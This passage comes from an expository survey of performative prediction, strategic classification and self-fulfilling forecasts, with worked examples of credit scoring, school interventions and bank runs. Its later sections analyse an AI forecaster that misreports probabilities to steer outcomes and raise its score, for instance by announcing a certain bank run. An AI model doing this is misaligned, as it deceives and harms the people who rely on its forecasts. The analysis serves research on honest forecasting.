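|---|---|---|
| Convex | Gradient descent | Order of 1/√T |
| Strongly convex | Retraining on all past data, or gradient descent | Order of (log T)/T |
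| Squared or logistic loss of a linear model with d parameters | Online Newton step, which also tracks curvature | Order of d(log T)/T |

These rates are for the expected gap. A guarantee that holds with high probability for a single run adds a term of order 1/√T.

The school can therefore escape its cycle by retraining on all the data so far instead of only the latest. Starting from 0, its forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and so on. From the third onwards, they alternate between exactly 1/2 and values that fall towards 1/2. The stability gap shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, because every mixture in this example has a positive gap.

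Suppose the school deploys the forecasts 0.50 and 0.52 equally often. After 0.50 every student drops out, for a loss of 0.25. After 0.52 none does, for a loss of 0.2704. The average loss is 0.2602. Half of all outcomes are 1 and half are 0, so the best fixed forecast is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture is therefore stable to within about 0.01, yet each forecast is wrong by about a half each time it is used. Anyone who knows which model is in use can predict the outcome perfectly. The mixture still meets the definition because the definition compares it only with fixed models, not with ones that change with the deployed model. For the same reason, low regret doesn't protect a learner from an opponent who knows its rule.

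Few parents would accept this outcome either, because the school uses a lottery to decide which students get help that would have worked for all of them. The outcome is still stable, so by that test the school has no reason to change anything.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem extends to several institutions whose models jointly shape the data, such as competing navigation apps. An earlier convergence result for this case required the squares of the firms' ρ values to add up to less than 1, which rules out ten firms with ρ = 0.4. Farina and Perdomo require only that every firm run a no-regret algorithm. The resulting mixture assigns probabilities to combinations of models, one per firm, so the firms' random choices may be correlated. In game theory, too, such correlated equilibria are far easier to compute than Nash equilibria. Mixtures of policies play a similar role for agents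 in reactive environments.

Farina and Perdomo also cover populations that respond to the whole history of deployed models, as listeners do on a music platform. Here they guarantee only that no fixed model would have done better on the data that arose during deployment, and deploying the same models again could produce quite different data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) obtains convergence in history-dependent settings by separating the part of the distribution that reacts to the model from the part that doesn't.

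*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows with a counterexample that the loss does have to be convex. Let the outcome z always equal the forecast θ, which is between 0 and 1, and let the loss be 1 − (z − θ)², which falls as the forecast moves away from the outcome. Every model then has the maximum loss of 1 on its own data. For any mixture of models, always forecasting either 0 or 1 would lower the loss on the mixture's data by at least 0.25. The example is contrived, but the losses of neural networks aren't convex in their weights either, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

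### Getting there with few deployments

A no-regret algorithm may have to deploy hundreds of models before its mixture is nearly stable. This is a problem for a platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. For d parameters and a stability gap of δ, Farina and Perdomo's later method needs on the order of d log(1/δ) deployments, ignoring smaller factors.

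The method tracks a region containing every rival that could still beat all the models deployed so far. It deploys a model from the middle of the region, collects a batch of data and measures the average gradient of the loss. Because the loss is convex, only rivals on the downhill side can do better on those data, and the method discards the other side. It stops when the region is so small that no rival beats every deployed model by more than about δ. The minimax theorem from game theory then guarantees that the deployed models can be weighted so that no rival beats them by more than about δ on average. The method can compute these weights from the recorded gradients, without further deployments.

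For the school, this means repeatedly halving an interval. A forecast of 0.5 leads to an outcome of 1, so only higher forecasts could have done better, while 0.75 leads to an outcome of 0, so the next forecast should be lower. The next deployments are 0.625, 0.5625, 0.531 and 0.516. After these six deployments, an equal mixture of 0.5 and 0.516 has a stability gap of about 0.008. Retraining on all past data, starting from 0, takes about 280 rounds to bring the gap below 0.01.

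Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better when high accuracy is required. They construct populations in which each deployment reveals only the height and slope of a hidden function at one point, and finding a stable mixture is at least as hard as finding the function's minimum. The number of deployments is modest for a credit score with twenty weights but far too large for a model with millions of parameters. Gradient descent is better for a large model when low accuracy is enough, because its bound on the number of deployments doesn't depend directly on d.

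If ρ is at most 1, the method can produce a single approximately stable model instead of a random mixture. It does this by finding a mixture that meets a slightly stronger condition than stability and averaging the parameters of the models in it. Earlier methods that learn from samples had no guarantee at ρ = 1. Averaging fails for the school, which has no finite ρ. The average of 0.50 and 0.52 is 0.51, and at that forecast every student gets help, so a forecast of 0 would have been exactly right.

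### From a pilot to the whole population

All these results assume that the institution learns from the same population it serves, but often it tries a model on a few users first. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how much worse such a model can do after a wider release, when both the pilot users and everyone else react to it. In the worst case, the two groups react in opposite ways. For example, drivers in a San Francisco pilot might follow a navigation app and make its forecasts come true, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area ignore it and make its forecasts wrong. The pilot results would then mislead the institution more as they improved.

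Rodemann and colleagues use the share of pilot users whose data change after deployment to bound the damage. They illustrate the bound with German records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, supposing a job centre had used a model to assign training. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them. With 95 percent confidence, the model's loss on the original population exceeds its loss on the changed sample by at most 0.3. Sampling error accounts for only 0.01 of this bound, and the changes in 3 percent of the sample account for the other 0.29. The guarantee is loose, since a model that gives everyone a 50 percent chance has a loss of only 0.69 on the same scale.

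The bound implies that the more of its clients a job centre helps, the less sure it can be that what it learns from them applies to others. The bound also grows with each round of retraining on the pilot group, exponentially if the reaction is strong enough. Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend releasing the model fitted before anyone had reacted, and using the later pilot rounds to estimate how many people will react. This gives the tightest guarantee for the wider population, but that first model will usually not be stable, so the institution would still face pressure to retrain it after release.

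## People who change their behaviour to suit the classifier

Strategic classification studies people who know how a classifier works and spend money or effort changing their features to get a better decision. This behaviour is one common mechanism behind a distribution map. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) begin with school admissions, where parents who learn that the classifier counts books in the home can fill an attic with unread books. They argue that keeping the classifier secret is a weak defence because details leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from the decisions.

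### The learner moves first

Hardt and colleagues model this as a game:

1. The learner publishes a classifier f, which gives each set of features either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
2. Each person, with original features x, sees f and may present different features y at a cost c(x, y).
3. The learner's score is the share of people whose decision matches the correct label for their original features.

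A person's best response is the choice that maximises the decision minus the cost:

Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection on this scale, so a rejected person moves to the accepted point with the lowest cost if that cost is less than 2, and otherwise stays put. The learner knows the costs and chooses the classifier that will be most accurate after everyone has responded. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one party commits first, anticipating the other's best response.

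The main theorem assumes that costs are separable, meaning that they have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

Books have separable costs, since going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books and getting rid of books is free. With separable costs, an efficient algorithm can learn from labelled examples a classifier whose accuracy in the game is as close as desired to the best possible. This holds even if the correct labels follow a rule too complicated to learn efficiently by ordinary means, because everyone who moves can go to the same accepted point, the one with the lowest c₂. The learner can therefore replace any classifier with a cutoff on c₂ without changing who is accepted, and only has to find that cutoff.

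Separability is a strong assumption because, as *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out, it makes moving between any two sets of features costless in at least one direction. If one applicant has better grades and another has more work experience, at least one of them could match the other's features at no cost. Hardt and colleagues also handle costs that are the minimum of k separable functions, but the running time grows exponentially with k. For general costs, they prove that even closely approximating the best achievable accuracy is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP.

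Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. Perdomo and colleagues generate a data point from D(θ) by drawing a person (x, y) from the original population and replacing x with that person's best response to the model θ, while the outcome y stays the same. The Stackelberg equilibrium is the performatively optimal model, whereas ordinary retraining is a search for a stable one.

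### Moving the bar

Suppose that people's original scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that those with at least 0.6 are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and raising a score through coaching costs 2 per unit. Coaching can lift a score past 1 but doesn't make anyone more qualified. Nobody will pay more than 1 for acceptance, so nobody raises their score by more than 0.5.

If the learner sets the bar at 0.6, everyone who starts at 0.1 or above gets in, and half of all decisions are wrong. So the learner moves the bar to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Someone who starts at 0.6 can just break even by reaching it, while someone at 0.59 would have to give up 1.02 for something worth 1. Every decision is correct again, but every qualified person now has to move up to be accepted. Those who start at 1 give up 0.2 to do so, and those who start at 0.6 give up the full value of being accepted.

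| Bar | Original score needed to get in | Wrong decisions | Average cost to a qualified person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.35 | 25% | 0.16 |
| 1.1 | 0.6 | 0% | 0.60 |

When the bar is highest, unqualified people can't gain from knowing the rule and spend nothing on coaching, so only qualified people still inflate their scores.

Retraining might never reach the optimal bar, 1.1. With the bar at 0.6, everyone between 0.1 and 0.6 presents a score of exactly 0.6. They are all unqualified, so the retrained model puts the bar just above them, and they raise the scores they present to match. The bar keeps rising this way until it reaches 0.85, where half of the people bunched at the bar are qualified and excluding them no longer reduces errors. Every bar from 0.85 to 1.1 is stable, but only 1.1 is optimal. A learner that stops at 0.85 gets a quarter of its decisions wrong,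 yet no other model would do better on the data it has.

### Who pays for the accuracy

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the last column of the table the social burden. It is the average, over people who deserve acceptance, of the least they would have to spend to be accepted:

Social burden of f = expected value of min c(x, x′) over accepted points x′, given y = 1

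Milli and colleagues assume that worsening one's prospects takes no effort and that improving them takes more effort the further one goes. Under this assumption, any classifier more accurate than the one that ignores strategic behaviour also has a higher social burden. The Stackelberg equilibrium has the highest accuracy, and no bar worth considering has a higher burden. Under slightly stronger conditions, they also prove that the Nash equilibria form an interval with the Stackelberg bar at the top, as the stable bars do here. They see this as a reason to consider the lower equilibria.

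How much accuracy to give up depends on the setting. After a natural disaster, the people who most need aid may be the least able to spend anything on proving their need, but false claims use up aid that others need. In such cases, Milli and colleagues suggest a bar between the two extremes.

The burden can also fall unevenly. In a sample of 301,536 FICO credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the lending threshold therefore increased the burden on creditworthy black borrowers more than on creditworthy white borrowers. The scores are real, but the researchers assumed how much of a burden it is to raise a score by one point, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

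Groups can differ in costs as well as in scores. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, give a formula for the bar that classifies a single group perfectly. If τ is the true qualification level and c(x) is the cost of reaching score x, the bar is

σ = c⁻¹(c(τ) + 1)

With c(x) = 2x and τ = 0.6, this gives a bar of 1.1. Now add a second group that is just as qualified but has a cost of 5 per unit, perhaps because its members can't afford good coaching. The right bar for this group is 0.8. If the learner has to use one bar, 1.1 rejects members of the second group who start between 0.6 and 0.9, and 0.8 admits members of the first group who start between 0.3 and 0.6. A bar in between makes both kinds of mistake. Hu and colleagues prove that the unqualified people admitted always come from the low-cost group and the qualified people rejected always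 come from the high-cost group.

A subsidy meant to help the group with higher costs can leave some applicants worse off and none better off. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the learner pays 44 percent of that group's costs and then finds it worthwhile to raise the bar from about 0.40 to 0.55. Some qualified members of the subsidised group now miss out. Those who still have to raise their scores to get in pay more than before, despite the subsidy, and so do members of the other group. The learner can avoid this by promising to keep its decisions the same when it introduces the subsidy.

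### Gaming and real improvement

So far we have assumed that raising a score doesn't change whether a person is qualified. If applicants instead raise their scores by learning the material, then with a bar of 0.6, everyone who starts at 0.1 or above studies until they qualify. 90 percent of the population ends up qualified, and every decision is correct. A bar of 1.1 would give people below 0.6 no reason to study, and only 40 percent would be qualified. Data collected before the learner announced a bar would look the same whether or not raising a score changes a person's qualification, so the learner can't use that data to decide which bar to choose.

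*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), examines when a rule can encourage the right kind of effort. A person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions, and the evaluator sees only the resulting features. In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework, and the teacher decides how much the test and the homework count.

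Suppose that a teacher sees only a student's test and homework marks. An hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If only the test counts, the student cheats. If the two marks count equally, study earns 2 points an hour and either kind of dishonesty earns 1.5, so the student studies. Any weight on the test between one third and two thirds has the same effect. But if cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour, half an hour of each adds 2.5 points to both marks, more than an hour of study does. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks can then make study the best choice.

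Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some weighted sum of the features will encourage the effort a teacher wants, unless students can do better on those features by shifting their effort elsewhere. If they can, more complicated rules don't help either, provided that higher marks never lower the overall grade.

The teacher still has to know that studying causes learning. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, show that this kind of knowledge is unavoidable. Their example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the policy improves the applicants. If good engineers simply tend to contribute more, the policy only produces more contributions. The paper measures the improvement that a classifier f encourages by the change in the true outcome Y that people's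 responses cause:

I(f) = average Y after people respond to f − average Y before

Miller and colleagues count people's response to a classifier as improvement if I(f) is positive and as gaming otherwise. They prove that a general method for designing classifiers with positive I(f) could be used repeatedly to discover which variables cause which. Designing classifiers that encourage improvement is therefore at least as hard as causal discovery.

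Checking whether a classifier uses causal features is also not enough to tell whether it will lead people to improve. A coding test measures skill without creating it, but if learning to program is the easiest way to pass, a classifier based only on the test will still make applicants more skilled. Miller and colleagues also note that the word "gaming" usually reflects the operator's point of view; an applicant may have a good reason to game a bad rule.

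### When the population leads

In the games so far, the learner commits and people react at once. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) that the order depends on how quickly each side adapts. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers tailor their emails to it, so the filter leads. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, and they need emails that will still get through after the filter has adjusted. Ride-sharing drivers have done something similar by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then logging back on.

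Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a learner that updates much more slowly than the population reaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the learner leads, while one that updates much faster reaches the equilibrium in which the population leads. Both sides can prefer the equilibrium in which the population leads.

Suppose a learner uses linear regression to predict an outcome that equals a person's original feature plus noise, where the feature has mean 0 and variance 1. The learner multiplies the feature each person presents by a weight θ. People want high predictions, and everyone can inflate their feature by up to 2. If everyone inflates it by μ, the most accurate weight is 1/(1 + μ²).

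- When the learner leads, people inflate by the full 2 whatever positive weight it picks. The learner chooses a weight of 0.2, and people gain 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.
- When the population leads, it expects the weight to fall as μ rises. Its gain is μ/(1 + μ²), which is highest at μ = 1. The weight is 0.5, and people gain 0.5.

The learner's loss (half the squared error, excluding noise) also falls from 0.4 to 0.25. Both sides benefit because people inflate less. They do so only because they expect the learner to retrain. If it froze the weight at 0.5, they would immediately return to inflating by 2. A memoryless distribution map can't represent this response to the update rule.

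There are two reasons for caution about this example. First, the model has no constant term, and adding one could subtract any inflation that everyone shares. Zrnic and colleagues do, however, prove a similar result for logistic regression where only people with negative labels can move. In that setting, neither side does worse when the population leads, and sometimes both do better. Second, the theory treats the population as one player. A single applicant who inflates by 2 barely changes the weight, so it isn't clear why individuals would hold back without some way of coordinating.

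### Tests with simulated reactions

The original paper on performative prediction tested retraining on a strategic version of credit scoring. Perdomo and colleagues took 18,357 real credit records, about 45 percent of them from people who had defaulted, and simulated how the applicants would react. Applicants could change three of the ten features: the number of open credit lines, how much of their credit they used, and the number of property loans. They wanted a low predicted chance of default and paid a cost of 1/(2ε) times the squared distance they moved. The best response is then

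new features = old features − ε × the model's weights on them

so ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was large. In a version with only two features, the models swung back and forth. Updating the model by one gradient step per deployment gave the same pattern but took longer.

With the paper's settings, the convergence theorem could apply only if ε was below about 0.027, and 0.01 was the only tested value below that limit. At ε = 0.01, a weight of 0.5 makes people move a feature by 0.005 standard deviations, which hardly counts as gaming. The paper also plots risk and accuracy during retraining at ε = 80, nearly 3,000 times the limit.

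A classifier that ignores strategic behaviour can lose much of its accuracy. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reran a spam experiment based on the one by Hardt and colleagues, and found that a standard model's accuracy fell from 81 percent to about 54 percent once spammers could respond, when guessing would have scored 50 percent. It also trained classifiers under more general assumptions about how hard it is for people to change their features, and found that a mild penalty for burdening people improved their outcomes with little or no loss of accuracy. These experiments use a formula to generate people's reactions, so they test the algorithms but not the assumption that people choose their best response.

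### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory has made the learner's task look harder. Anagnostides and colleagues show that, unless P = PLS, the learner can't always efficiently find even a local optimum, which is a classifier that no small change would improve. PLS is a class of local search problems, and nobody knows a reliably fast method for the hardest of them. More data may not help. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) constructs a simple class of classifiers that becomes impossible to learn once people respond to the classifier, even though the costs of responding are very simple.

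Other work models people's choices more realistically. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's question to people who don't fully understand the classifier or what causes what. These people put in only enough effort to have a reasonably high chance of passing, instead of always trying to score higher. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) uses promotion and relegation between levels to encourage improvement over time. Its fairness condition requires equal long-term outcomes for groups that start from different positions, but the paper warns that groups for whom effort is harder may still lose out.

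*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proposes adding the risk of an audit. In the threshold example, suppose the learner keeps the bar at 0.6 and audits half of the people it accepts, and each audit reveals the person's original score. Unqualified people who are caught lose their place and pay a fine of 1. An unqualified applicant who cheats then has an even chance of gaining or losing 1, and must also pay for any coaching, so cheating isn't worth it. Every decision is correct and qualified people pay nothing. But this works only if audits can recover the original scores, and the learner has to pay for the audits.

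## Predictions that make themselves true

Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling every couple of years, began as an observation about past chips. The semiconductor industry then planned around it. Gordon Moore said that such a forecast becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every firm expects to fall behind if it doesn't keep pace with the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this effect as useful because a shared forecast helped firms, investors and governments coordinate.

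A prediction can help make itself true without containing any insight. In an experiment with 201 people, reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI system predicted their choice. Whatever participants did, the system always predicted two boxes for one group and one box for another. Participants in the first group adapted, and the system's accuracy rose significantly although the system had learned nothing. In the second group, accuracy stayed about the same. Someone who saw only the first group's results might well have concluded that the AI was getting better at predicting people's choices.

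Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) imagines a machine built only to make accurate forecasts. People believe it, so if it predicts that stocks will rise, they rise. The machine can therefore make accurate forecasts by announcing outcomes that the announcement will cause, even though nobody asked it to influence the stock market. Whether a forecaster has a reason to do this depends on how we score it.

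### Scores that reward honest forecasts

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p for some event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The quadratic score is

S(p, y) = 1 − 2(y − p)²

If the event's true probability is q, the expected score is

S(p, q) = 1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)²

As with squared loss, the two subtracted terms are the event's randomness and the forecaster's error. A forecaster who can't influence the event can change only the error, and does best by announcing p = q. A scoring rule is called proper if an honest report always gets the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is also strictly proper. It is the negative of the loss used to train large language models.

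Now let f(p) be the event's probability once the forecaster has announced p. Oesterheld, Treutlein, Cooper and Hudson, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, assume that the forecaster knows f and the person asking doesn't. They call a report honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it, so that

p = f(p)

An honest forecast is therefore a fixed point of f, and with a strictly proper score it is also performatively stable. The performatively optimal forecast is the one with the highest expected score. That score is the formula above with q replaced by f(p), so the forecaster can raise it by steering the outcome as well as by being accurate.

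The person asking has a practical reason to want honesty. If the gap between p and f(p) has no limit, nobody could base a decision on an announced 30 percent, because the actual probability could be almost anything.

### A newspaper predicts a bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

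f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these three forecasts are honest. Every other forecast is wrong to some degree, but some score better.

| Announced probability of a run | True probability afterwards | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.838 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.820 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.520 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

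Announcing that a run is certain earns the highest score, 0.892. The announcement is false, since the bank still has a 5.4 percent chance of escaping, but it makes the outcome so predictable that the error hardly affects the score. A forecast of 0.1 would have been honest and left the bank fairly safe. The result is similar under the logarithmic score, where the best announcement is about 97 percent and the true probability is then about 94 percent.

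Suppose instead that the newspaper replaces each forecast with the probability that the forecast led to. Starting from 0.5, it would announce 0.476, 0.446 and 0.410, and continue down to 0.1. From 0.7, it would announce 0.718, 0.738 and 0.759, and continue up to 0.9. Any start below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and any start above it leads to 0.9. The forecast of 0.6 is honest, but repeated updating reaches it only by starting there. Near 0.6, f has a slope of about 1.2, so each round widens the gap between the forecast and 0.6. The slopes at 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.4 and 0.64, so gaps near those points shrink. A newspaper that had already announced a run with probability 1 would update to 0.946, then 0.926, and settle at 0.9, so correcting the forecast would not undo the panic.

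This updating can happen without anyone planning it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes operators who keep asking a forecaster the same question because the answer keeps changing. Each new answer accounts for how people will react to the last one, until the answer stops changing. The forecaster doesn't need a model of itself to reach this fixed point. Two forecasters that each have information about only the other's predictions could move towards one in the same way.

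### Why the best forecast is almost never honest

A forecaster that announces 80 percent gets a quadratic score of 0.92 if the event happens and −0.28 if it doesn't, so it then has a stake of 1.2 in the event happening. For an announced probability p, this stake g(p) is the score if the event happens minus the score if it doesn't. For the quadratic score, g(p) = 4p − 2, which is zero only at 50 percent.

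For any smooth proper score, a small increase in p changes the expected score at the rate

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p)

Here g′ and f′ are the slopes of g and f. The first term rewards the forecaster for moving the forecast towards the truth. The second is the stake multiplied by the forecast's influence on the event, and it rewards steering the event. The first term is zero at an honest forecast, so if the second isn't also zero, the forecaster can do better by moving the forecast slightly in one direction.

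An honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore be the best one only if, at that point, the forecaster has no stake or a small change in the forecast has no effect on the event. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when f is drawn at random from a smooth enough distribution, neither condition holds, with probability 1. They prove the same for forecasts over more than two outcomes. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 are exceptions. If announcing that a run was certain made it certain, the announcement would be honest and would get the top score.

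"Almost never" may be less serious in practice than it sounds. The theorem assigns probability zero to an event being completely unaffected by the forecast, but rain is unaffected by it, and forecasters have every reason to be honest about rain. The theorem also doesn't specify the size of the error, which could be tiny.

### How large the error can be

Setting the rate above to zero gives the error of the best forecast when that forecast lies between 0 and 1:

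p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p)

If f changes by at most L per unit change in p, the error is at most L times the largest value of |g(p)|/g′(p). For the quadratic score, this maximum is 1/2, so the error is at most L/2. The same bound holds if the best forecast is 0 or 1.

Suppose the event's probability moves a quarter as far as the forecast does, and the only honest forecast is 70 percent. The best-scoring announcement is then 80 percent, which makes the true probability 72.5 percent. If the only honest forecast is 83.3 percent, the best-scoring announcement is 100 percent and the true probability is 87.5 percent, an error of 12.5 points, exactly the limit. The logarithmic score has a tighter limit of about 0.22L, or 5.6 points here. Under that score, a false claim of certainty is never worthwhile, because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite.

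Steering can also lead to outcomes people like. The lender whose default rate is 0.06 + 0.4p would get its best quadratic score by forecasting no defaults, and 6 percent would then default instead of 10. In the newspaper's case, however, forecasting to get the best quadratic score makes a bank run nearly certain.

A forecast with a small error can also have a large influence on the outcome. In a case that Oesterheld and colleagues use in a proof, the only honest forecast is 80 percent, and below that level the true probability falls by 0.97 points for each point the forecast falls. If the forecaster announces 0, the true probability is 2.4 percent. An auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find an error of only 2.4 points and might be satisfied, although the announcement had made the event nearly 78 points less likely than the honest forecast would have. If the true probability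 changes by at most L points for each point of change in the forecast, and L is below 1, then the distance from the honest forecast is at most the error divided by 1 − L. When L is 0.97, that limit is about 33 times the error.

Oesterheld and colleagues also ran a simulation with five possible outcomes. For each outcome, they randomly drew the distribution that would follow if the forecaster announced that outcome as certain. Less confident forecasts led to the corresponding mixtures of these distributions. They generated 1,000 such cases and abandoned 52 that took more than two minutes to solve. In the remaining 948, the forecast with the best quadratic score was on average 0.100 away from the true distribution in straight-line distance, about the same as moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. A quarter of the errors were below 0.042 and a quarter above 0.138.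 The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.152 away from the honest forecast.

The error correlated more strongly with the honest forecast's distance from even odds (0.41) than with how strongly forecasts influenced outcomes (0.31). This is because a forecaster near even odds has little to gain from any particular outcome. The simulation shows that sizeable errors don't require a specially built example. But it doesn't show how large they would be for a real forecaster, because random matrices aren't a sample of real populations and the simulated forecaster knew exactly how people would react.

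### Two outcomes can be fixed, three cannot

With two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. The bound depends on g(p)/g′(p), so we need a stake g(p) that grows very fast relative to its size. With the exponential g(p) = e^(Kp), this ratio is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K.

To keep the error within one percentage point when L is 1, we need K = 100. The penalty for a small misreport is then about 17 million times as large near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would want to pay a human forecaster millions of dollars at one probability and a few cents at another, and that an AI trained this way might be much worse at forecasting near 1/2. They also prove that for every proper rule with such a guarantee, the ratio between the largest and smallest penalties grows exponentially as the permitted error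 shrinks, even if we consider only probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4.

With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given L. The possible forecasts can be drawn as points in a triangle whose corners are the three outcomes, with the height of the ground at each point equal to the expected score for an honest forecast there. If the forecaster reports one point and the truth is another, its expected score is the height at the report, plus the slope there times the distance uphill from the report to the truth. Any part of the gap that runs sideways, along a line of equal height, doesn't change the expected score.

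Now suppose that when the report moves along a contour of equal expected score, people react in a way that moves the true probabilities toward a higher expected score. The forecaster can then misreport along the contour with almost no penalty and gain from the change in the truth. A steeper scoring rule doesn't help, because it increases that gain as well as the penalty. The proof shows that every rule has a stretch of contour straight enough for this to work.

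The unavoidable error might still be small, and a much better scoring rule than the quadratic one could exist. For small L, the proof rules out only guarantees better than about 0.013L, whereas the quadratic score's guarantee with three outcomes is about 0.82L.

Asking for a separate forecast for each possible action doesn't by itself restore the incentive to be honest either. Suppose a central bank asks how likely a run is with and without an emergency loan, and will choose the action with the lower forecast. The true figures are 30 percent with the loan and 90 percent without it. If the forecaster reports them honestly, the central bank makes the loan and the expected quadratic score is 0.58. If the forecaster instead says 95 percent with the loan and 90 percent without it, the central bank makes no loan, so the false forecast is never tested. The 90 percent forecast is correct, and the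 expected score rises to 0.82. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves that ordinary proper scores generally fail in this setting too, even though the chance of a run under each action doesn't depend on the forecast.

### Several honest forecasts

The problems so far have come from dishonesty, but a forecaster that always answered honestly would still have a choice in the bank-run example. It could announce 0.1 or 0.9, and its choice would largely decide whether the bank survived.

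Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. If the forecast is 0.1, the probability of success becomes 0.1, and if it is 0.9, the probability becomes 0.9. A forecast of 0.8 also makes itself true, but only precariously. The question gives no grounds for choosing among these answers. Heitzig accepts that the forecast has influence, since people consult a forecaster because they want the answer to affect what they do, but he worries that any rule for picking one answer gives a capable system something it could learn to exploit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the same concern about AI systems designed only to predict, which could end up free to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give.

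A strictly proper score can't be neutral among three or more honest forecasts. The expected score for honesty is a strictly convex function of the forecast, so an honest forecast between two others scores worse than at least one of them. In the bank-run example, this rules out 0.6. The quadratic score is symmetric, so 0.1 and 0.9 tie at 0.82, and a forecaster restricted to honest forecasts would have no reason to prefer the one that spares the bank.

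The exponential score breaks the tie in favour of 0.9, because its stakes rise with the probability of a run. The newspaper's forecasts would then be nearly honest, but they would almost always ruin the bank. We could reverse the score so that it favours 0.1, but we would have to know in advance that a low probability is the good outcome, and for the founder it's the bad one.

One precaution is to use such a forecaster only where there is a single honest answer and that answer is acceptable, but this requires knowing a lot about f. Heitzig proposes changing the form of the answer by having the forecaster report a set of probabilities. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making forecasters compete in a zero-sum game.

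### Training with the outcome held fixed

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, reply that a forecaster needn't optimise its influence. The newspaper's AI could announce p, wait to see whether there is a run, and then adjust p to score better on the outcome that occurred. Programmers call this a stop-gradient because the calculation of how to change p ignores p's effect on the world.

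The steering term g(p)f′(p) is now gone from the rate of change above, leaving only g′(p)(f(p) − p). For the quadratic score, the average adjustment is proportional to f(p) − p, so the forecast moves up when it is too low, moves down when it is too high, and stops only when it equals f(p). In the bank-run example, small steps of this kind take any forecast that starts below 0.6 to 0.1, and any that starts above 0.6 to 0.9.

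A suitable notion of regret also favours honest forecasts. The school that split its forecasts equally between 0.50 and 0.52 had low regret only against a single fixed forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the forecaster with an expert who knows f(p) after each announcement and can change its own forecast each time. The school does badly against that expert, who always knows whether students will drop out. Under mild conditions, a forecaster's average regret against such an expert goes to zero if and only if its average forecasting error does.

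Treutlein and Hudson consider this kind of forecaster safer for two reasons. Its reports are accurate enough to base decisions on, and it doesn't choose among the honest answers to serve a goal. Its starting point and the details of its training determine which one it gives. This removes a motive for steering but doesn't make the result any better for the bank. The newspaper's forecast of a run ends at 10 percent if it starts at 59 percent, and at 90 percent if it starts at 61 percent. Whoever sets the starting point therefore chooses the outcome, probably without knowing it. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that predictions which steer the world create new responsibilities for developers and regulators, and that researchers in the ethics of algorithms have paid little attention to such predictions.

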